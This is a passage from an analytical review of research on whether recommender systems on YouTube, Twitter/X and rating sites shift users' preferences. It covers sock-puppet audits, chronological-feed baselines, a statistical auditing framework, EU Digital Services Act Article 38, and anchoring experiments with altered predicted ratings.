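The researchers selected 32 centrist histories and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the total, so a random sample of this size would have contained hardly any. The paper calls the 125 histories "focal users", although some people supplied more than one.

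For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same viewing record for all of them. They chose their next 60 videos differently:

- The control bot continued with the videos that the real person had watched.
- The up-next bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The random-sidebar bot took one of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
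- The random-homepage bot took one of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts, so the researchers ran each set of four bots 2.6 times on average. This produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, so they replayed several months of viewing in two or three days.

### Subtracting the recommendations from the viewing

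The researchers define a user's preference as

preference = y(control) − y(rule),

where y(control) is the partisanship of what the control bot watched and y(rule) is the partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's later videos average 0.15 and the up-next bot's average 0.10. The preference is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so accepting every recommendation would have made this person's viewing less partisan. If the up-next bot had averaged 0.20, the preference would be −0.05, and the recommendations would have been more partisan than the person's own choices. The preference would be zero for a centrist whose control and up-next bots both average 0.01.

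"Preference" here is a difference between two sets of videos, so the study measures exposure and behaviour.

### What the bots watched

All three kinds of rule-following bot watched less partisan videos on average than the control bots. The gap was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Results were similar for far-left histories, and for the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots also subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

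They also estimated how the gap depended on the first 60 videos:

| Rule | Constant | Change for each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | +0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | +0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | +0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the positive constants as evidence that recommendations moderate viewing. As they write the equation, however, the constant is the predicted gap for a history with no centrist, right-leaning or far-right videos, not an average over users. The last column, which is more informative, implies that 20 more far-right videos in the first 60 would widen the up-next gap by about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation.

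The gap stayed about the same over the 60 steps. The researchers see this as consistent with viewing that becomes neither more nor less extreme over time, but the gap would also stay the same if the person's viewing and the recommendations became more extreme together.

They also looked at bursts, in which someone watches several highly partisan videos in quick succession. People tend to watch more such videos after a burst, possibly because the recommender overreacts to it. But when the first phase ended with a burst of two to four far-right videos, longer bursts predicted a wider gap between the control and rule-following bots. The researchers conclude that a burst signals a change in the user's preferences. The wider gap is evidence against an overreaction by the recommender, but it doesn't show what started the burst, since the person may have clicked on several recommendations in a row.

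In a second experiment, the researchers measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting an old interest. Bots replayed 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage was neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and a longer history slowed the decline. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another sock-puppet study in which earlier preferences also seemed to lose their influence on YouTube's recommendations.

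In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Reissman and Gardiner report Hosseinmardi's explanation that the sidebar depends more on the current video, while the homepage depends more on the user's preferences. The sidebar may therefore have changed quickly only because the bots were now watching centrist videos. The bots also watched nothing but centrist videos after the switch, whereas a person trying to drop an old interest might click on a far-right video still on the homepage and so renew YouTube's record of that interest.

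### A baseline without choice

The rule-following bots made no choices of their own, but YouTube still personalised their recommendations using the videos they had watched. They therefore provide a baseline without user choice, not a non-personalised baseline. Hosseinmardi explained in an interview with Analytics at Wharton (2024) that only the platforms could create an environment without algorithmic influence, so the team removed the user's preferences and agency instead.

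The experiment therefore shows whether people would have watched less partisan videos if they had accepted whatever YouTube recommended, but not whether they would have done so without personalised recommendations. The equation gives 0.05 for the person whose videos average 0.15 while the up-next bot's average 0.10, regardless of what that person would have watched on a YouTube without personalisation. Personalisation made their viewing more partisan if they would have averaged 0.12 there, and less partisan if they would have averaged 0.18.

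A recommender can also increase partisan viewing while recommending mostly moderate videos. Suppose 27 of the 30 videos in a sidebar score 0 and the other three score 0.30. A bot that picks at random will average 0.03, and a person who clicks only on the partisan videos will average 0.30. The equation counts the whole difference of 0.27 as preference, even though the person might have watched something non-partisan if YouTube had not offered those three videos.

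The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues shows that the error can also be in the opposite direction. Its centrist users saw more and more extreme videos when they clicked at random, which would suggest that the recommender pushes users towards extremes. But the recommender reduced consumption of extreme videos compared with free choice from the whole catalogue.

Some of the apparent moderation may also be a move away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from short videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election, and found an immediate shift towards entertainment and other non-political content. If the counterfactual bots' recommendations shifted in the same way, their average score could have fallen without their political videos becoming more moderate.

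Extra bots on fresh accounts, following the same rules from the same starting video, would have shown how much the 60-video history changed the recommendations. The second experiment came close to this by giving bots long or short far-right histories and then having them watch centrist videos. The lasting difference between their homepages is evidence that personalisation affected what the bots were shown, but not that it changes users' preferences.

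### Earlier influence in the recorded histories

The control bot's videos are also a poor stand-in for a person's own preferences because, like the viewing histories in the Netflix study, they partly result from earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge at the start of their paper that preferences and the platform influence each other, but when summarising their results they call the preferences "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the system.

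Suppose someone joined YouTube in 2018 with tastes that would have led them to videos averaging 0.05, and by 2022 recommendations had drawn them to videos averaging 0.15. An up-next bot that replays their 2022 history averages 0.10. The equation gives a preference of 0.05, and the recommender appears to moderate this person's viewing, even though it caused the entire rise of 0.10. Someone else might have always preferred videos averaging 0.15. Their bots could produce the same numbers, so researchers using this design can't tell the two people apart.

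The design therefore cannot detect influence from before video 61, where the comparison starts, because both histories include it. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same limitation.

Researchers who build recommenders have the same problem with their data. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, 2017) describes how evaluations with data from users who have already seen recommendations favour systems similar to the one that made those recommendations. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) proposes a way to separate recommended choices from intrinsic ones, given certain assumptions about how the recommender works and how users respond. Even a perfect separation would count tastes created by earlier recommendations as intrinsic.

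None of this shows that earlier influence was large, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), which used data from 2020, found that people who did not subscribe to extremist channels rarely saw or followed recommendations to them. But Liu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) that such findings leave open whether recommendations first introduced the subscribers to this content.

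Byline Times' *How YouTube's Algorithm Pushed People Into Neo-Nazism* (2026) reports that Tony Karas, a criminologist at City St George's University, studied how 40 activists in the British far-right group Patriotic Alternative described their own radicalisation. Three-quarters named YouTube as a key part of it, and some credited its algorithm or autoplay function. These are recollections, and Karas studied only people who had become activists, so they can't show how common such influence is. But a bot that replayed the later viewing history of someone influenced in this way would count the resulting taste as that person's own preference.

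### The researchers' position and later studies

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what users experience on YouTube depends mainly on their own preferences, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019, and that popular accounts overstate the algorithm's power to manipulate. Horta Ribeiro, a co-author, made a narrower claim in a post quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. The bot results support this narrower claim much better than the conclusion about preferences.

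The paper lists five limitations: YouTube's 2019 changes, the months-long gap between recording and replay, the lack of mobile data, accelerated viewing, and the scoring of whole channels instead of single videos. It does not list the influence of earlier recommendations on the viewing histories. A limited search found no published reply to the paper.

The counterfactual bots replayed only YouTube videos, so they may have missed the effect of people's other browsing. In preliminary results from 100 sock puppets, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) found that visiting news pages outside YouTube made its recommendations slightly more similar to known false claims, but only when the browser allowed tracking. If YouTube also uses people's other browsing, heavy partisans may get more partisan recommendations than their bots did, and the bots would then overstate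 how much the recommender moderates viewing.

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues avoided this problem by having real people use their own accounts. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) reports that 1,639 people took part in late 2020. Half chose videos freely, and half followed a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Brown and colleagues found mild ideological echo chambers, which they attribute mainly to users' behaviour, and no general path to increasingly extreme videos.

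However, Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an earlier analysis in which 14 of 527 rule-following participants had recommendations that became both narrow and extreme.

Using real accounts makes the recommendations more realistic, but it doesn't provide a non-personalised baseline. YouTube personalised the recommendations of both groups, and each account's history already included the effects of earlier recommendations.

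## Real users' feeds compared with unranked feeds

Twitter provides the non-personalised baseline that the YouTube studies lacked. It began with a chronological feed and kept it after introducing a ranked one, so researchers can compare what the two feeds show real users. Some researchers have also asked users which posts they want to see.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed, and it randomly assigned new accounts in the same way. By 2020 this control group had nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. Twitter became X in 2023 and the algorithm has changed repeatedly, so the results describe an earlier version of the ranking,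 although the sock-puppet audit of X in late 2024 also found that ranking favoured right-leaning posts.

The researchers measured reach, meaning the number of users who saw at least one of a given set of tweets on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Since the ranked group was four times as large, they defined the amplification ratio as

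a = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%,

where R is the number of people reached in the ranked group and C the number reached in the chronological group.

Suppose a party's tweets reach 1,000 people in the chronological group. With no amplification, they would reach 4,000 in the ranked group. If they reach 8,000, the ratio is 8,001/4,004 − 1, or about 100%, so ranking has doubled the party's reach. The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. They hardly change the ratio for large audiences, but tweets that reached three people in the ranked group and none in the chronological group would get a ratio of 0%.

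This version of the ratio counts people, whereas the sock-puppet audit compared shares of posts. Ranking could double the number of people who see a party's tweets without increasing the party's share of the average feed, by spreading the same number of tweets more widely.

Huszár and colleagues applied the ratio to tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that ranking favours extremes.

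However, when the researchers calculated the ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two politicians from the same party might both reach the same 100 people in a chronological group, and 200 people each in a ranked group of equal size. Each politician's amplification is then 100%. If they reach the same 200 people in the ranked group, the party's amplification is also 100%, but if they reach 400 different people, it is 300%. The right's advantage may therefore mean that ranking spread its tweets across more people, without favouring the typical right-wing politician.

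The control group was still partly exposed to personalisation. Its members saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted, which probably made the groups more alike and the estimates too low. They also got personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Some people in the ranked group temporarily switched to the chronological feed but still counted as ranked users.

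Even so, the control users had never had a ranked home feed, so this design is close to the inaction baseline. Huszár and colleagues measured only exposure, but Twitter could have estimated the induced preference shift over four years by asking both groups the same questions about their interests and politics.

### Which posts people say they want

If ranking shows someone more angry tweets than a chronological feed would, the algorithm may be exploiting a reflex, or it may be selecting angrier tweets that the person enjoys. A chronological baseline can't distinguish these explanations, because people choose which accounts to follow but not which of those accounts' posts they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore added a second comparison, with what users said they wanted to see, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

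In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological tweets.

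| Question about each tweet | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry does it make you feel? | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the latest political tweets from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues note that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed in Twitter's internal tests. The extra time is evidently a poor sign that they wanted the political tweets in that feed. It may also help explain why every major party in the 2020 study gained reach.

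Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but it also contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The imbalance may partly reflect the small pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, as it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents.

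This study measured immediate reactions to tweets. It couldn't detect a lasting shift in preferences, because every participant read tweets from both feeds. What people say they want may also reflect years of using a ranked feed.

A survey reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* in September 2026 illustrates the problem on a small scale. Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may have led people to like them.

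### Whether ranking matches people's values

Opinions about single posts may be fleeting, so *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined users' basic values instead. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension recorded each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. Using posts from followed accounts as the baseline, the researchers estimated how each value affected a post's chance of appearing in the ranked feed.

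The researchers used a rank correlation to compare people's own values with the values in followed accounts' posts and with the values that ranking amplified. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.302 for the followed accounts' posts, with no difference between the parties, and −0.150 for the amplified values. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that fitted those values less well.

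| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication found a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the difference between the parties is better established than any misalignment for Republicans.

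Personalisation may not have caused that difference. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated amplification across all users rather than separately for each person. They found that ranking promoted posts about tradition, rules and security, and demoted posts about caring. If those priorities are closer to the average Republican's, applying the same ranking rule to everyone could produce the difference.

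The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, and X's 2023 weights strongly favoured replies over likes, so the algorithm could have learned to show them more such posts. This is plausible, but the study did not test it causally and had little data on replies. It recorded 961 engagements by 149 people, of which 6.8% were replies, which would be only about 65. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the study in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the study, users' likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went mostly to posts that fitted their values.

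According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X did not respond to a request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post that the algorithm had once favoured replies but no longer did. He said angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude a month earlier by giving far more weight to predicted replies to friends. The article gives no data to support that figure. Bier's account doesn't contradict the study, which used feeds from 2024, and it supports the suspicion about replies.

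*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to rank posts by how well they match the values users say they hold. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers".

### An audit against each user's baseline feed

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose a test that doesn't require surveys or users' personal data. They argue that regulators should compare each feed with what its user has chosen, because American free speech law makes it hard to impose a single standard of acceptable content.

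The baseline feed contains only content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and followed accounts. It can be chronological, but the proposal's default is a random selection of those posts. The platform may add advertisements and suggested posts to its own filtered feed, as long as that feed stays close to the baseline.

Cen and colleagues define a filtered feed's closeness to the baseline by what people would do after seeing each. In this hypothetical comparison, the same person sees the filtered feed in one world and the baseline in another, then faces the same choices in both, such as where to eat or whom to vote for. The platform's algorithm is "decision-robust" if nobody could confidently tell from the decisions which feed the person had seen.

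An auditor can't observe parallel worlds but doesn't need to. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, reason that a platform's filtering affects decisions only through the content people see. If two feeds are statistically indistinguishable, the decisions that follow from them will be too. The audit therefore compares the feeds:

1. Invent a user, with a list of followed accounts and a history of clicks.
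2. Have the platform run both its filtering algorithm and the baseline algorithm for that user. The auditor sees the two feeds but not the code, which is known as black-box access.
3. Shuffle the feeds, so that the test doesn't depend on which is which.
4. Summarise each feed with a statistical model, for example by its share of political posts.
5. Fail the platform if the two summaries differ by more than a set threshold.
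6. Repeat for the other invented users. A single failure is enough to fail the audit.

With one feature, the platform fails if

(θ′ − θ″)² × I > 2c/m.

Here θ′ and θ″ are the estimates for the two feeds, and m is the number of posts in each. The Fisher information, I, measures how precisely a post reveals θ, and equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for a yes-or-no feature. The auditor calculates the left-hand side using each feed's estimate in turn, and the platform can fail on either result. The constant c comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the false alarm rate, α, that the auditor will accept. For a 5% rate, c is 3.84.

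Suppose 38% of posts in the baseline feed and 43% in the filtered feed are political, which is about the difference the sock-puppet audit found on X. The left-hand side is 0.05² × 4.24 = 0.0106 using the baseline feed's estimate, and slightly less using the filtered feed's. With 100 posts in each feed, the threshold is 0.077, so the platform passes. It would fail only if the filtered share reached 52%. With 1,000 posts in each feed, the threshold falls to 0.0077, so the platform fails with the same five-point difference.

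If both feeds come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm for each invented user is guaranteed to be at most α once the feeds are long enough. When the model has only one parameter, no other unbiased test with the same false alarm rate is better at detecting a real difference. ("Unbiased" means more likely to raise the alarm when the feeds differ than when they don't.) With several parameters, decision robustness is guaranteed only approximately.

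A pass can therefore mean either that the feeds are alike or only that they are short. The mathematics also treats posts as independent draws, so it ignores their order, even though people pay most attention to the top of a feed. The auditor also has to model the right features. For example, a count of political posts would miss an algorithm that replaced calm political tweets with angry ones, and Milli and colleagues found much like this on Twitter.

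For detecting preference shifts, the test works best as a screen. A platform that kept passing with long feeds and a rich model could do little to move people's preferences away from where the baseline would have taken them. A failure would show only that users' exposure differed from the baseline. Cen and colleagues accept that the baseline feed of someone who follows conspiracy theorists will contain conspiracy theories.

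### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

Users choose which accounts to follow, but a chronological feed is still a flawed baseline for their preferences because it favours whoever posts most. If someone follows ten friends who each post once a day and a news outlet that posts 40 times a day, the outlet takes up 80% of the chronological feed. If ranking reduced this to 40%, an auditor comparing shares of posts would report an amplification of −50% for the outlet and +200% for the friends. This could be mistaken for suppression of news if the user simply cares more about their friends.

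Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They estimated that accounts became more visible as they posted more, but less than proportionally. In their simulation, a chronological feed led people to spread their retweets over more accounts, and the accounts' audiences overlapped more across groups. Under the model's assumptions, a chronological feed can therefore broaden what people pay attention to even though it rewards frequent posting.

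The platform also partly shapes which accounts people follow. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their ranked feed, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed. In an experiment on X reported in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, people assigned to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists.

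Comparing a user's ranked and chronological feeds can hide most of a platform's influence if the platform has also changed whom the user follows. Suppose activists write 5% of the posts in a new user's chronological feed. After a year of ranking and suggestions, the user follows more activists, whose share is now 24% in the ranked feed and 20% in the chronological one. An auditor comparing these two feeds would measure 20% amplification. Comparing the ranked feed with one built from the accounts the user followed at the start would give 380%. Saving the original list of accounts would let researchers report both figures, though they would need a control group to know how many activists the user would have followed anyway.

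Even the original list of posts would reflect the effect of ranking on what people write. If people have learned that angry posts reach more readers, the chronological feed will also contain more angry posts, and comparing the feeds will understate the effect of ranking.

*The Missing Link* reports that connections such as friends and follows account for only 7% of the content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Switching users of these platforms to a feed of followed accounts would replace most of the content and reorder the rest, so researchers couldn't attribute a difference in preferences to ranking alone.

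### What Article 38 gives auditors

Twitter chose to keep a control group. In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The article doesn't specify how the alternative should order posts, so a platform could offer a chronological feed or a list of popular items.

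Much of the pressure to enforce the article has come from campaign groups. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes a case that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the non-profiled option and making it permanent. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled in October 2025. Meta appealed, but changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026. In March 2026, the digital rights organisation EDRi filed a complaint that YouTube made its non-profiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach (EDRi, 2026).

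The European Commission has concentrated on other duties. In December 2025 it issued its first non-compliance decision under the Act, fining X €120 million. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA*, the breaches concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to public data. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover how it manages the risks of its recommender systems. As of late 2026 there is no sign of a Commission decision enforcing Article 38, though the Commission raised the option the article requires in an investigation of an online shop early that year. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, therefore overstates the case a little when it complains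 that the Commission has left the article "effectively dormant".

The article is still useful to auditors because researchers can ask volunteers in the EU to switch to the non-profiled option, or run sock puppets on it, without the platform's cooperation. Both feeds run at the same time and on the current version of the platform. But researchers need to assign the option at random and check what it shows, because platforms can implement it differently and change it during a study.

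A non-personalised option that doesn't stay switched on is a particular problem because it can make the measured shift too small. In the gardening example, the personalised feed shifted preferences by 0.8 points. If people in the baseline group spent 30% of their time back on the personalised feed, and the effect were proportional to time, researchers would measure a shift of only 0.56 points.

Researchers could also use Article 38 to approximate the inaction baseline by recruiting people as they join a platform and assigning some of them to the non-profiled option from the first day. The article applies to each recommender system, so that option should arguably extend to suggestions of accounts to follow, which were still personalised for Twitter's control group.

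## Controlled experiments on ratings, spending and beliefs

Comparing feeds reveals what a platform shows people, but researchers have to measure the people themselves to find out whether the platform changes them. Some have done this in the laboratory by altering one small part of a recommender, the star rating it predicts a user will give.

### Altered predictions for television and jokes

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes three such studies, which later formed the 2013 journal article *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* The studies tested whether a predicted rating acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards itself. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps.

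In one study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. A control group of 29 saw no predicted rating. The others read that a recommender system predicted they would give the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, but the researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and the control group gave it 3.22. The high and low groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Only the low group differed significantly from the control group, and only on a one-sided test.

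Those averages exclude 60 people who read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap among them was 0.25 stars, which was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that a system that seems unreliable influences people less. This is plausible, but the difference between the two gaps, from the study's figures, is 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

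Another study used a real recommender, trained on the ratings that participants in the sitcom study had given to other programmes. The recommender picked a programme that each of 197 people had not seen, and the researchers showed each person its actual prediction, an altered prediction or no prediction.

| Rating shown | People | Average of own rating minus true prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 stars above the prediction | 51 | +0.40 |
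| The true prediction | 51 | +0.13 |
| None (control) | 48 | +0.14 |
| 1.5 stars below the prediction | 47 | −0.12 |

The gap between the high and low groups was 0.53 standard deviations. But people who saw the true prediction gave almost the same average rating as people who saw none, so against this baseline, the recommender working as intended caused almost no average shift. True predictions could still have pulled each person towards their own predicted number, some up and some down. That would have made the differences in the last column less spread out, but their standard deviation was 0.96 with the true prediction and 0.94 without one. This shows no sign of such a pull, though groups of about 50 are too small to rule it out.

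The remaining study varied the size of the error. Each of 61 people rated 50 jokes to train the recommender on their tastes, then 40 more with a prediction displayed. Ten of those predictions were genuine, and the researchers had moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Most participants also rated ten jokes with no prediction, as a control. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star added to or subtracted from the prediction. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants.

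The same group repeated the joke experiment with seven ways of displaying the prediction in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019). Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none of the seven displays removed it, according to the study's appendix. A limited search for work from 2025 or 2026 found no independent repetition of the television studies.

### Changed enjoyment or a changed answer

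A higher rating could mean that people enjoyed the programme more, or only that they gave a higher number to the same enjoyment. In the sitcom study, some participants saw the predicted rating only after watching the episode. Among them, the gap between the high- and low-prediction groups was 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 among those who saw the prediction beforehand. The difference between these gaps was not significant. A prediction shown after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed it while watching, although it might change how they remember it. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction acts as an anchor while people are deciding on their rating.

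Effects on spending are harder to explain in this way because prices and star ratings are on different scales, so people can't simply copy the number they have seen. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, the same group asked people to price digital songs. Participants first rated at least 50 songs so that a recommender could predict how much they would like 40 songs they did not own. The researchers displayed random ratings in one experiment and altered versions of real predictions in another. In a third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before pricing it.

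Higher displayed ratings raised the price people would pay in all three experiments. Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) summarises the increase as 10–15% for each extra star. The regressions in the online appendix also allow a comparison with the effect of a person's existing taste, as predicted from their earlier ratings. An extra displayed star raised the price by 56% as much as an extra star of predicted liking when the ratings were random, by 26% when they were altered predictions, and by 24% when people had to listen first. The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because its model also lets the effect vary with a song's place in the sequence. The experiments therefore can't show whether listening first weakened the effect, but the effect clearly remained.

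Choices may be harder to influence than prices. In *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018), 1,107 people, nearly all students, each received a budget of €1.98 to buy up to two of ten 1960s songs at €0.99 each. They could listen for as long as they liked, and spent about 17 minutes on average. Star ratings, download counts and personalised recommendations had essentially no effect on which songs sold, although people listened to more songs when they saw this information. A song's position on the screen did affect its sales.

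This doesn't directly contradict the pricing experiments, which used false ratings. The stars in Antenore and colleagues' study reflected how often a control group had bought each song, so they mostly pointed to songs that people were likely to choose anyway. Antenore and colleagues also measured each song's share of total sales, which would hide the effect of recommendations that moved some buyers towards a song and others away from it.

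### Personalised predictions against average ratings

Shops often display the average rating from all customers, which is the same for everyone and so provides a non-personalised baseline for a personalised predicted rating. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2016) reports several laboratory experiments in which people saw a personalised prediction, an average rating, or both, and then gave their own rating. The two kinds of number biased people's ratings by similar amounts when shown separately. Showing both had no more effect than showing one, and people who saw both tended to follow the personalised prediction.

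The anchoring effect therefore doesn't depend on personalisation, and an audit that compares personalised predictions with average ratings can miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a programme 3.2 stars when they see no rating, and 3.5 when they see a rating of 4.5, whether that rating is an average or a personal prediction. The personalised display shifts ratings by 0.3 stars relative to no rating and by zero relative to the average. An auditor who used only the average as a baseline would find no shift, although the personalised display distorts people's answers as much as the average does.

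Even if the average effects are equal, the spread of people's ratings could differ, because an average rating pulls everyone towards the same number, whereas personalised predictions pull people towards different numbers.

How a system presents its choices also matters. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) reports three experiments in which lists of top-ranked items caused no discernible bias in later ratings, whether or not the lists were personalised. The feeds on TikTok and X don't show users a predicted rating for each post, so the anchoring results don't directly apply to them. These feeds could still change preferences in other ways, such as by repetition.

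### Beliefs about unseen films

A recommendation can also change what people choose by giving them information. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not stream them. They tracked 1,006 users over about six months in 2021 and surveyed them about films they had not seen.

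For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. A lottery sent one film from each group to each of these sets:

- Control: the site neither recommended the film in its "top picks" nor asked about it.
- Exposure only: the film could appear in a survey, with its title and poster but no predicted rating.
- Recommendation: the film could appear both in the survey and among the user's top picks on the homepage.

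The survey asked what rating people expected to give each film and how certain they were. The lottery assigned films rather than people, so each user served as their own control. However, the control films were also personalised, because the algorithm had selected all 750 films for that user. The experiment therefore measures the effect of recommending a suitable film, not of personalisation compared with a random or popular selection.

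When Aridor and colleagues restricted the comparison to groups in which a film had appeared in a survey or recommendation, people watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films. A looser measure, based on when users entered ratings, showed a larger effect of exposure (1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%). On both measures, recommending a film increased viewing more than showing it in a survey did.

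Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work largely by changing beliefs. But on average, recommending a film changed neither people's uncertainty about it nor the distance between their expected rating and the platform's prediction. Effects appeared only among people who were already uncertain. At the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating 0.055 stars towards the prediction.

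These changes in belief are too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, people were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and 3 points more likely if they were completely certain than if they were completely uncertain. Even for the most uncertain users, the measured changes in belief would add only about 0.1 points to viewing, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added beyond the effect of exposure.

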